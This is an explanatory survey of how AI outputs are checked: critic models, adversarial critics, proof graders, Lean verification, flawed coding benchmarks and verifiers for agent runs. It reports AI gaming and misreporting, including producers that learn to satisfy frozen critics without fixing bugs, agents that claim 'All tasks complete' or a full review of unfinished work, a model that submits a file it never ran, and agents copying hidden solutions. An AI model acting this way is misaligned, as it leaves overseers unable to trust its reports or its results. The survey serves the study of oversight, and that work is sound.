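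A critic's invented flaws do more damage when most of the work is sound. Suppose 20 of 100 programs have a serious bug, and a critic finds 16 of them but also reports a non-existent bug in 20 of the 80 sound programs. Then 20 of its 36 reports are false. A reader who accepts every report will reject a quarter of the sound programs, and a reader who has seen many false reports may start to ignore the true ones.

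The remedy in CriticGPT was to search over critiques. For each piece of code, the system wrote 28 critiques and kept the one with the highest value of

predicted rating + λ × number of passages it objects to.

Suppose a short critique has two objections and a predicted rating of 1.0, and a long one has five objections and a rating of 0.4. With λ = 0.1 added for each objection, the short critique scores higher, 1.2 to 0.9. With λ = 0.3, the long one scores higher, 1.9 to 1.6. Changing λ makes the critic more or less aggressive without retraining it, but McAleese and colleagues could not tell which setting would lead to the best training data, because testing each one would have required a complete round of data collection and training.

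Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critiques and deleted or edited its comments produced critiques that covered about as many bugs as the model's own and contained fewer invented problems. The model alone did not achieve this combination at any setting of λ. The teams still reported more false or trivial problems than people working without the model.

This remedy depends on people who understand the code well enough to recognize a false report. The programs in the experiment were short, and McAleese and colleagues did not test bugs that spread over many lines or files, as they can in the large projects that reviewers now face. OpenAI acknowledged in its post about CriticGPT, *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*, that supervising future agents would require methods for long and complex tasks. McAleese and colleagues also suggest that a single critique may be much weaker than a multi-step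 procedure such as debate, in which another model could answer a false objection.

### One objection, settled by an outside check

An invented flaw does little harm if something other than a person can test the objection. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea with a training method called reinforcement learning with an adversarial critic. The method is meant for tasks with many requirements, such as writing a biography in which every claim should be true, or a program that should handle every possible input.

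An output meets all of its requirements exactly when it meets the one on which it does worst. So there is no need to check every requirement if a critic can find the one most likely to fail. For each output, the critic names a single requirement c, and an outside check, such as a comparison with Wikipedia or a test run, returns R(c) = 1 if the output meets it and 0 if it doesn't. The producer learns to raise the average of R(c), and the critic learns to lower it:

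max over producers, min over critics, of E[R(c)].

If the outside check is reliable, it will refute any flaw the critic invents, so a sound output keeps its reward. The remaining error is a missed flaw. If the critic names a real flaw in 70% of faulty outputs, the other 30% receive full reward, and the false acceptance rate is 0.3.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, learned to write eight-sentence biographies. Training with the adversarial critic raised the share of claims that Wikipedia supports from 0.653 to 0.889. An older method that checks every claim reached 0.867. This small difference in accuracy matters less than the difference in the number of checks. The older method made about 439,000 checks and the new one about 77,000, which is 5.7 times fewer. With four-sentence biographies, the new method made 4.4 times fewer checks than the older one.

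The gains on programming were modest. Training with the critic raised an instruction-trained 7-billion-parameter model's average score over several benchmarks from 55.1 to 56.6, compared with 55.9 for a method that ran all available tests. It took about 192,000 test runs, while the other method took 7.86 million. Part of that reduction came from a smaller training set rather than from the critic, because Wu and colleagues trained on only 2,000 of the roughly 22,000 problems.

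They also replaced parts of the method to see which mattered. The table shows the average number of true and false claims per eight-sentence biography for the smaller model, Qwen3-4B.

| Training | True claims | False claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 0.619 |
| Outside check replaced by random verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 | 0.607 |
| Critic frozen during training | 17.8 | 3.8 | 0.825 |
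| Critic trained along with the producer | 21.6 | 4.8 | 0.817 |

Training on random verdicts left the model slightly worse than no training. Training with the frozen critic reduced the number of true claims in the biographies, even though it produced the best figure in the last column. The producer had learned to make fewer claims, which gave the critic less to object to. When the critic kept learning, the biographies contained more true claims and fewer false ones than before training.

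A frozen critic also became less effective on code. Over three rounds of training, the share of its test cases that exposed a real error dropped from 42.3% to 33.9%. Its test cases became minor variations of earlier ones, and the producer learned to pass them without fixing the underlying bugs. When the critic was trained along with the producer, the share stayed above 39%.

### Grading the grader

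Mathematical proofs in ordinary language are harder to check externally. Human experts can grade them, but expert time is expensive. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, first trained a model to grade proofs by listing a proof's problems and then scoring it 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). If the model's answer followed the required format, its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s was the expert's score and s′ was the model's.

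This reward does not depend on the list of problems. Suppose a proof has a fatal gap in step seven. A grader that gives it 0 because of an imaginary error in step three receives the full reward of 1, the same as a grader that finds the gap, so reinforcement learning does not favour finding the real gap over inventing an error.

Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek dealt with this by training a second grader. It reads the proof and the first grader's analysis, and scores whether the reported problems exist and justify the first grader's score. It learned from experts' ratings of such analyses. The first grader's reward is the product of the two scores, so an analysis based on an imaginary error earns nothing if the second grader recognizes that the error is imaginary.

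After this change, the average quality rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the first grader predicted experts' scores as accurately as before. But the second grader supplied those ratings, and the first grader had been trained to raise them. Some of the increase may therefore come from analyses that earn higher ratings without being more accurate. Expert ratings of the same analyses would have been better evidence.

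The second grader also allowed DeepSeek to label new proofs without experts. For each proof, the system writes many analyses, and the second grader checks each analysis that reports a problem several times. If it confirms enough of the analyses that give the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms none of the reported problems, the proof gets a 1. DeepSeek sends unclear cases to experts or discards them.

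The second step is necessary because repeating the analysis increases the chance of a false objection as well as the chance of finding a real error. Suppose one analysis has a 10% chance of finding a subtle error in a flawed proof and a 5% chance of inventing an error in a sound one. With 64 independent analyses, the chance that at least one finds the real error is 1 − 0.9^64, or 99.9%, but 96% of sound proofs will also receive at least one false objection. Shao and colleagues argue that removing false objections is feasible because examining a reported error is easier than finding one. As with averaged votes, repetition doesn't help with an error that all 64 analyses miss.

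In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced the experts completely. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgment but give no figure.

The last training step taught the producer to criticize its own proofs. Before this step, it tended to rate its proofs as correct even when the separate grader easily found flaws. The new reward weighted proof quality at 0.76 and self-assessment quality at 0.24. A producer that writes a worthless proof and rates it accurately gets 0.24, while one that rates the same proof as perfect gets 0. Only a correct proof with an accurate assessment gets the full reward of 1.

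Human experts graded the resulting system's best proofs for problems from several competitions. The system solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. It found these proofs through an extensive search, repeatedly revising its attempts and looking for proofs that passed all 64 of its own checks. The results are good evidence that the whole system works, but they don't show how much the second grader contributed.

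### Tests with known flaws

Researchers can check whether a critic's objections are true by comparing them with errors that experts have already marked, which avoids relying on another model that shares the critic's training. Recchia and colleagues assembled five datasets of solutions marked in this way, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming, and a mix of law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. They measured separately whether a model could tell flawed solutions from correct ones and whether it could name the actual error.

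On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o recognized flawed solutions about as well as o3-mini and Claude Opus 4, but was worse at saying what was wrong with them. The best model on these questions named the first error in 69% of flawed solutions. Even when given the correct solution for comparison, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 agreed with the experts only 79% of the time. Some of the disagreement is probably about exactly where a mistake begins.

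In the hardest test, the arguments reached the right verdict about a computer program for the wrong reasons. DeepSeek's second grader is meant to catch this kind of failure. The best model identified the fault in 40% of these arguments, compared with 77% in a more general set of faulty arguments about the same programs. Human programmers identified it in only 26%, which suggests that the experts often disagreed about what the fault was. Another model judged whether each answer matched the expert's description, and it may also have marked some correct answers wrong. The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well score higher. Even so, critics seem least likely to notice bad reasoning when they agree with the conclusion.

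### How trained judges age

A test built from known flaws covers only the models whose errors it contains. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how well judges trained on the outputs of older models assess those of newer models. They divided nine open models into four weak ones, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and five strong, mostly newer ones, which solved 42% to 50%. Each judge saw two answers by the same model, one right and one wrong, and had to pick the right one.

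Singh and colleagues trained nine judges on answers from the weak models, using three base models and three training methods. On the mathematics problems, all nine were 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points less accurate with answers from the strong models.

The strong models' wrong answers may be harder to recognize, so this drop alone doesn't prove that the judges were out of date. A better measure is how much retraining helps. Judges trained on the strong models' answers were 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate on those answers than judges trained on the weak models' answers. The benefit was at most 2 points for judges that only learned to imitate good verdicts, and at least 4 points for judges whose training also contrasted good verdicts with bad ones.

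Retrained judges did at most slightly worse than old ones on older work. On answers from the weak models, they ranged from 3.3 points worse to 2.1 points better than the judges trained on those models' answers. For two of the three base models, continuing to train an old judge on new answers brought it to within a point of one trained on the new answers from scratch.

New questions reduced judges' accuracy more than new producers did. In all but one of Singh and colleagues' 18 comparisons on the mathematics problems, judges were less accurate on questions absent from their training data than on familiar questions with fresh answers, by up to 10.2 points. A judge's accuracy on familiar questions is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on new ones, even if the test uses new answers. The largest of the three judges, with 24 billion parameters, had the biggest drops, so using a larger judge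 won't necessarily solve the problem.

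## Checking with tests, tools and formal proofs

When a checker can run tests or other tools, its verdict no longer depends only on a language model's judgment. How much a pass establishes depends on the tool. A unit test runs a program on one chosen input and compares the result with the expected one, so a pass is conclusive for that input but only suggestive for others. A solver searches for values that make a logical formula true. When used to look for an input on which a program fails, it may find one, prove that none exists, or run out of time. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from axioms, definitions and earlier results by fixed rules.

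Mathematicians have turned to proof assistants partly because some proofs are too long for people to check. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* gives the example of Tom Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the most efficient way to pack spheres. The proof consisted of hundreds of pages and extensive computer calculations, and after years of work the referees could not certify all of it. Hales then looked for a way to have a computer check it. The proof assistant Lean applies its rules mechanically, unlike DeepSeek's grader, which reads proofs in ordinary language and can misjudge them. However, someone must first rewrite the proof in Lean's formal language.

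A checker is sound if it never accepts a wrong answer, so that f = 0. Precision then has no ceiling, so even a weak producer can retry until an answer passes. A producer that is right 5% of the time has a 95% chance of at least one right answer in 60 independent attempts, and a sound checker that also recognizes right answers will find it.

### Planning and puzzles

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) compared a model's criticism of its own answers with a sound external checker. One of the tasks was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four given numbers by arithmetic to make 24. With 4, 7, 8 and 8, one solution is (7 − 8/8) × 4. A few lines of code can check an answer. For planning problems, a program called VAL can check whether a plan is valid.

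The researchers divided self-criticism into three jobs: judging the answer, writing a critique and using the critique. The models of the time did all three badly, and the errors added up, so the final answer was often worse than the model's first guess. Performance improved when the external checker supplied the verdict and the critique. It was also good without any critique, when the model made many guesses and the checker picked a correct one. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from having a reliable verdict.

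In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) suggests two reasons why earlier researchers were more optimistic about self-criticism. They often tested it on tasks for which nobody can write a sound checker, so a model's mistakes as a critic were hard to notice. In other experiments, an external simulator was in effect doing the checking.

Newer models may well criticize their own plans better, but planning researchers still use external checkers. *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026) uses VAL to select valid plans for training a specialized model. In its results, specific error reports from outside the model occasionally fixed a nearly correct plan but did not reliably produce valid plans, which suggests a limit to what feedback can do.

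Even a sound checker enforces only the rules it is given. In the Game of 24 example, 8 × 4 − 8 also equals 24, but it leaves out the 7. A program that only calculates the result would accept it.

### Faulty tests in coding benchmarks

Omissions like this are common in the tests used to grade coding agents. SWE-bench, the source of the Django patches, takes its tasks from issues that developers have already fixed, and grades a model's patch with tests that accompanied the developers' fix. The model sees the issue but not the tests, which may depend on choices the issue doesn't mention.

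OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, those that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. The audit found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required particular details of the developers' solution. In 26, they checked functions that the description didn't ask for. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

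In one task from pylint, a tool that analyses Python code, the developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`. The tests import it by that name, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In a task from the mathematics library sympy, the original fix dealt with three issues. The tests cover all three, but the description given to the model covers only one.

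The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, and faulty tests are one reason for failure. The 82 flawed tasks put the minimum for all 500 at 16.4%. This selection also makes overly lenient tests hard to find, since models tend to pass them. The Django experiment is better evidence on leniency, because its stricter tests failed many patches that had passed the benchmark's own tests, although many of those failures were debatable.

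A model can also pass an unfair test by remembering the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue did not specify. In its written reasoning, the model referred to the Django version that had introduced the parameter.

OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had examined the 731 public tasks, along with models' attempts at them, and flagged 286 as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final judgment, finding 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task, and this review found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about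 30% of the tasks are broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so the true figure could be higher.

The engineers chose lenient tests as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review by agents. The best pass rate had reached 80.3%. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, models must have passed some of them, either because the tests missed incomplete work or because the models happened to match details that the tasks left out.

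### One requirement, formalized wrongly

A formal specification, unlike a test suite, can cover every possible input. But someone has to translate the requirement into logic, and a small mistake can make the specification useless. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HumanEval. A function receives a list of numbers and must return the last position, counting from 0, at which a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. For the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, the right result is 1, because the 0 in position 1 is smaller than the 6 before it and the numbers only rise after that.

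Call such a position a drop, and let r be the function's result. One attempt at a specification is:

r = −1, or (there is a drop at r and no drop after r).

This accepts the right result for every list. It also accepts −1 for every list, including the one above, because the translation has lost the condition attached to −1. The correct specification is:

(r = −1 and there is no drop anywhere), or (there is a drop at r and no drop after r).

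A program that returns −1 without looking at the list satisfies the first version. Lean would accept a proof that it does, and the proof would be valid. Dai and colleagues describe a program with a less obvious bug. It searches the list backwards and stops one position too early, so it returns −1 for the example list. Only the correct specification exposes the mistake. The faulty specification accepts every right result, so finding its flaw requires testing it on wrong results too.

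A specification is sound if it accepts only intended results, and complete if it accepts all of them. The faulty version is complete but unsound. Leaving out −1 would make it sound but incomplete, because it would reject the correct result for a list that never drops. Benchmark tests that are too strict are likewise incomplete, and lenient ones are unsound.

When Qwen3.6-Flash formalized this requirement 30 times, eight attempts made the mistake described here and only five were correct, so a vote among the attempts would choose the wrong version. Dai and colleagues also cite an experiment in which GPT-5 wrote specifications for HumanEval tasks. Of the specifications that accepted the correct program, only 39.5% rejected every buggy variant.

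### Writing the specification in two unlike languages

Dai and colleagues try to catch such mistakes by having the model write the specification in two formal languages with different structures. They hope the model is less likely to make the same mistake in both.

The model first writes ten drafts in ordinary logic. A program cuts the drafts into fragments, which become the building blocks of two new languages. The program chooses the cuts so that every draft can be written in both languages but has a different structure in each. For example, the statement "if p, then q" might take two blocks in one language, "if p, then …" and q, and three in the other, "if …, then …", p and q.

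The model then writes ten specifications in each language. Every block stands for a piece of ordinary logic, so a solver can compare specifications across the two languages. The method accepts a specification only if the solver proves it equivalent to one in the other language.

To test the idea, the researchers measured how often two wrong specifications were wrong in exactly the same way. On HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, the rate was 25.23% for pairs in ordinary logic and 21.88% for pairs across the two new languages. On harder problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench, the corresponding rates were 10.07% and 5.72%. The errors still coincide fairly often, particularly on HumanEval+. The specifications in both languages come from the same drafts, and in most cases where the method accepted a wrong specification, none of the drafts was correct.

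Comparing the method with two simpler ones shows the benefits and drawbacks of its extra strictness. Voting accepts the largest group of equivalent specifications. Round-trip checking translates a specification into ordinary language and back, and accepts it if the new version is equivalent to the original. The figures are averages over three model settings. An accepted specification counts as correct if it rejects the results of every buggy program tested, it rejects no correct result, and the solver confirms at least 80% of the correct results.

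| Method | HumanEval+: tasks with an accepted specification | HumanEval+: accepted specifications that are correct | LiveCodeBench: tasks with an accepted specification | LiveCodeBench: accepted specifications that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 73.3% | 58.1% | 48.8% | 44.3% |
| Round-trip checking | 64.6% | 54.7% | 52.0% | 29.0% |
| Two languages | 29.8% | 67.3% | 8.8% | 58.2% |

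The two-language method accepts a specification for far fewer tasks than the other two methods, but the drafts included a correct specification for only 39.2% of HumanEval+ tasks and 13.0% of LiveCodeBench tasks. The other two methods must therefore have accepted wrong specifications for many tasks. The two-language method improves on voting, using about 1.4 times as many tokens, but about a third of the specifications it accepted on HumanEval+ and two fifths on LiveCodeBench still did not count as correct.

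Disagreement between the languages can also reveal that the requirement itself is unclear. In another HumanEval task, the program must check whether one word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside another, but the task description doesn't say what should happen if the first word is empty. In one language, all ten of the model's specifications required "true" in this case, while in the other, eight of ten required "false". A solver can't determine which answer the user wants, but the conflict shows what to ask them.

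### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog for mathematicians learning Lean.

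OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had Lean code. OpenAI also revised 14 others, with changes including repaired proofs and corrected claims, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

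Lean catches sign errors that break an argument, because a later step no longer follows. But the withdrawals are weak evidence that the manuscripts with Lean code are more reliable. All three trace back to a single error, and more than half of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so the error could easily have fallen among them by chance. A better reason to trust a formalized result is that Lean checks each step. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), he is concerned that some of the proofs without Lean verification contain errors, possibly serious ones.

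OpenAI had taken more care with a smaller release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August. It helped formalize the proofs in Lean and took responsibility for their correctness. Infobae reports that Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should also have announced the verified manuscripts first in October.

A paper can come with Lean code that doesn't check its main claim. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code does not state the main theorem, according to a passage from the Xena post that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper, and OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved more than that.

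Readers also have to check that the code doesn't use Lean's keyword `sorry` to skip part of a proof, or add an axiom that assumes what it should prove. Lean itself poses a small risk, because it has had a bug that undermined its soundness. Xena advises testing AI-generated Lean code before relying on it, and noted in November that nobody had yet done this systematically for OpenAI's release.

A formal proof can also establish the right theorem by a different argument from the one in the paper. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) reports that the Lean proof of an earlier OpenAI result, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, does not correspond to the written proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen still thinks that the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models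 may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem is true, but Lean has not checked the written proof, which people will read to understand why the theorem holds.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, even harder than deciding whether a program stops, so no program could translate every text faithfully. This doesn't rule out a faithful translation of a particular theorem. Someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true can rely on Lean to check the proof, but still has to compare the formal statement and its definitions with what the mathematicians meant.

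## Checking long runs by agents

A checker can examine a patch or a proof as a single finished object, but an agent's run may take hundreds of steps and often leaves behind a changed environment, such as edited files, a rebuilt database or an order on a shopping website. The only sign of a failure may be one screenshot from the middle of the run. Agents also do things nobody asked for, like adding a warranty to a purchase, and they can reach the right end state by forbidden means, such as copying the answer from a hidden file.

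### Outcome, trajectory and report

An outcome check examines the state the agent leaves behind. A trajectory check examines the record of its actions and observations. A report check tests whether the evidence supports the agent's own account of what it did.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a database task that looked finished but wasn't. Newly created, rebuilt and recovered tables had to have the same indexes, which are structures that speed up searches. Two tests that compared indexes passed, and the agent reported "All tasks complete." But if a table's primary or foreign key already combined several columns, the code stopped before making sure the indexes existed.

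An outcome check that only reruns the two tests would accept this work. A check that builds a table with such a key and inspects its indexes would reject it, but whoever designs the check has to think of that case. The table below adds two invented variations on the same task.

| What happened | Outcome check | Trajectory check | Report check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code skips some tables, and the agent reports that everything is complete | Accepts, unless a test covers those tables | Accepts, if every step was allowed | Rejects, if it demands evidence for each requirement |
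| The code is right, but the agent copied it from a hidden solution and reports only that the tests pass | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| The code skips some tables, and the agent reports which ones | Rejects, if a test covers those tables | Accepts | Accepts |

People who set a task for an agent have to decide how much it matters how the agent completes it. The human annotators for *OSReward* (2026), a test of checkers for agents that operate computers, failed any answer the agent had not obtained or verified through the environment, even if it was correct. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes scoring scripts that were too strict. Its annotators audited the scripts for a computer-use benchmark and found about 35 successful runs among those the scripts had rejected, but no failed runs among those they had accepted. In one of the rejected runs, the agent had used typed commands instead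 of the graphical interface.

An agent's own report is the easiest evidence to read and probably the least reliable. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unread files. Runs with such claims were more likely to miss planted defects than runs in which the agent read at least part of every file.

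An agent's admission of failure seems to be much more trustworthy than its claim of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared agents' final reports with their trajectories and found contradictions in nine reports that claimed completion, but in none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. In one of the nine, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output on both development cases, but the file it submitted differed from every version it had run. A checker can catch this without understanding the program, by comparing the submitted file with the versions in the trajectory.

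Many claims in research papers written by agents take more work to check because the evidence is in the accompanying code. *Beyond the Text* (2026) tested ReAgent, a system that reads the code and runs it. Its verdicts from reading and from running both matched the human annotators' for 70.83% of the repositories, compared with about 35% for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Running the code was the easier part, with 90.63% agreement for ReAgent and about 79% for Codex.

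### What a checking agent sees and does

Many checkers of web agents read the agent's reasoning and actions along with some view of the final page. The agent's own statements can mislead them. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row and wrote that it was the one requested, and the judge accepted this. In another run, the agent wrote that it had applied a search filter after several failed attempts, and the judge repeated the claim.

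Giving a checker more information doesn't necessarily help. When Lù and colleagues gave a judge based on GPT-4o mini only the final screenshot of each run, 64.5% of the runs it accepted were successful. Adding a text description of the page's structure lowered this to 62.1%.

Long runs make it harder to choose which evidence to give a checker. A checker given only the last few screenshots may miss an earlier mistake, while one given every screenshot has to find the relevant one among hundreds. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's Universal Verifier, a checker that selects evidence separately for each requirement.

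The checker first writes a list of criteria from the task alone, before seeing the trajectory, because a model that writes and scores criteria in one go tends to fit them to what the agent did. It then rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion and keeps the k most relevant per criterion. For a run with 100 screenshots and six criteria, that means 600 ratings, but with k = 5 the checker studies at most 30 screenshot-criterion pairs closely. It scores the criteria once from the actions alone and again with the screenshots, which take precedence over the agent's claims. In a separate pass, it looks for side effects that the criteria don't cover.

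The Universal Verifier gives two verdicts. One is the process score, which is the number of points the agent earned divided by the number available, counting only criteria that turned out to apply. Suppose the task is to put organic blueberries in a shopping cart, or ordinary ones if the shop has no organic. Finding the shop is worth 2 points, choosing organic berries 3, choosing ordinary berries 3, and adding them to the cart 2. If organic berries are in stock, the criterion for ordinary ones doesn't count. An agent that picks the organic berries but doesn't add them to the cart then scores 5/7, or 0.71. It would score 5/10 if every criterion counted.

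The outcome verdict is a yes or no on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, and here it is no. The two verdicts also differ if a website requires a login the agent doesn't have. The agent can get full marks for process even though the user gets nothing. In training, using the process verdict avoids penalizing an agent for obstacles outside its control, but someone deciding whether to rely on the result needs the outcome verdict.

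Code checkers differ mainly in what they are allowed to do. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes checkers that read a fixed excerpt from those that can explore the whole project. Its checkers could take up to 100 steps to search files and trace the dependencies between them, but they couldn't run the project's code. The Claude reviewers of the Django patches could run code but still accepted roughly half or more of the wrong patches. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found that GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could explore the project and run code than when it saw only the proposed change.

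### Accuracy against human labels

Lù and colleagues had experts label 1,302 runs by four models on five sets of web tasks, then tested 12 judges against the labels. The most precise judge, based on GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8%, which means that 30.2% of the runs it accepted had failed. It accepted 83.1% of the successful runs.

These two figures would imply a false acceptance rate of 0.15 if 30% of runs were successful, and 0.36 if half were.

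Fixed rules, the official way of scoring most of these tasks, had a precision of 83.8% but accepted only 55.9% of successful runs. One rule required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named the park. Such errors can change which agent looks best. On WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of common kinds of websites, experts judged that GPT-4o succeeded in 42.3% of runs and Qwen2.5-VL in 33.3%. The rules gave 25.6% and 29.5%, and a GPT-4o judge gave 50.0% and 52.6%, so both automatic methods ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o.

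Rosset and colleagues report false acceptance rates for the Universal Verifier and two older checkers, WebVoyager and WebJudge. Microsoft's annotators labeled 140 runs, and outside annotators labeled another 106. The table gives the false acceptance rate f and true acceptance rate t on each set.

| Checker | Model | f, Microsoft's labels | t, Microsoft's labels | f, outside labels | t, outside labels |
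|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.69 |

The rate of 0.01 probably makes the checker look better than it is, because its designers improved it over 32 experiments by measuring its agreement with Microsoft's labels. On the outside labels, which are a better test, acceptance by the Universal Verifier multiplies the odds of success by about 8.6, compared with 2.9 for WebVoyager with the same model. So the design seems to matter, although a stronger model alone cut WebVoyager's false acceptance rate by more than half. But the Universal Verifier also rejects almost a third of successful runs. All the runs in both sets came from one small Microsoft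 agent, Fara-7B, and a stronger agent's failures may be harder to spot.

Human labels for long runs are uncertain. After the outside annotators had seen the Universal Verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their outcome verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. Rosset and colleagues plausibly attribute the changes to failures that the annotators had missed, but some annotators may have deferred to the verifier. Rosset and colleagues also re-examined 30 runs that the experts for *AgentRewardBench* had labeled successful and counted 8 as failures under their own guidelines.

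Models disagree with each other even more. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), two models from different companies judged whether the official verdict on each of 150 runs was right and, if not, whether the scoring or the task was at fault. They disagreed on 74 runs, which people had to settle. *SeekJudge* (2026) adds labels for individual steps. Only about 500 of the 5,000 steps are errors, so it reports F1 instead of accuracy.

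The same uncertainty affects code. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), a Claude model and a GPT model reviewed 1,854 patches that had passed their tests. Claude marked 705 (38%) as wrong and GPT marked 1,088 (59%). Two of the researchers then examined 15 patches that the automatic audit had marked as wrong, without seeing its verdicts. One judged 10 wrong and the other 12. Many patches that pass tests are evidently faulty, but estimates of how many depend heavily on which model checks them.

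### Code review in daily use

Trębacz and colleagues describe a code reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its Codex models. It reviews every pull request (a proposed code change) at OpenAI, and by October 2025 it was also reviewing more than 100,000 external pull requests a day. The team drew on CriticGPT but considered it unsuitable for deployment because it was built for simpler tasks.

They deliberately accepted that the reviewer would miss some problems in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. A comment is worth making if this expression is positive:

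P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking the comment − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a bug would take 60 minutes to fix later, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 15. The reviewer should then comment if it is more than 27% sure that the bug is real. For a bug that would take only 10 minutes to fix later, the threshold rises to 80%. A comment about a typo in someone's private notes may not be worth making even if it is correct.

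Precision here is the share of the reviewer's comments that are right. Favouring it makes each comment more useful but makes a lack of comments less informative, because the reviewer leaves out problems it is unsure of. This is the wrong trade-off for a filter that has to keep faulty code out. OpenAI makes the opposite choice when checking a model's code during training, because catching as many mistakes as possible matters more there than avoiding false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a single checker used for both purposes could fail at both. They also worry that teams will treat a clean review as a guarantee.

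Developers at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led to a change, compared with 53% of comments on code written by people. Trębacz and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewer remains similarly effective on code from the same underlying model. These figures cover only problems the reviewer raised, so they don't measure how many it missed.

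In a separate test on bugs that people had already confirmed, the reviewer found a large share of them with a small fraction of the computation it took to write the code. But when the researchers reduced the reviewer's computation, its performance fell faster on code written by models than on code written by people. The test leaves out bugs that nobody had found, which may be the hardest.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, describe the growing review workload that makes such reviewers attractive. They followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The company reached that goal after ten months. By then, there were 3.1 times as many pull requests in total as in early 2025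 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

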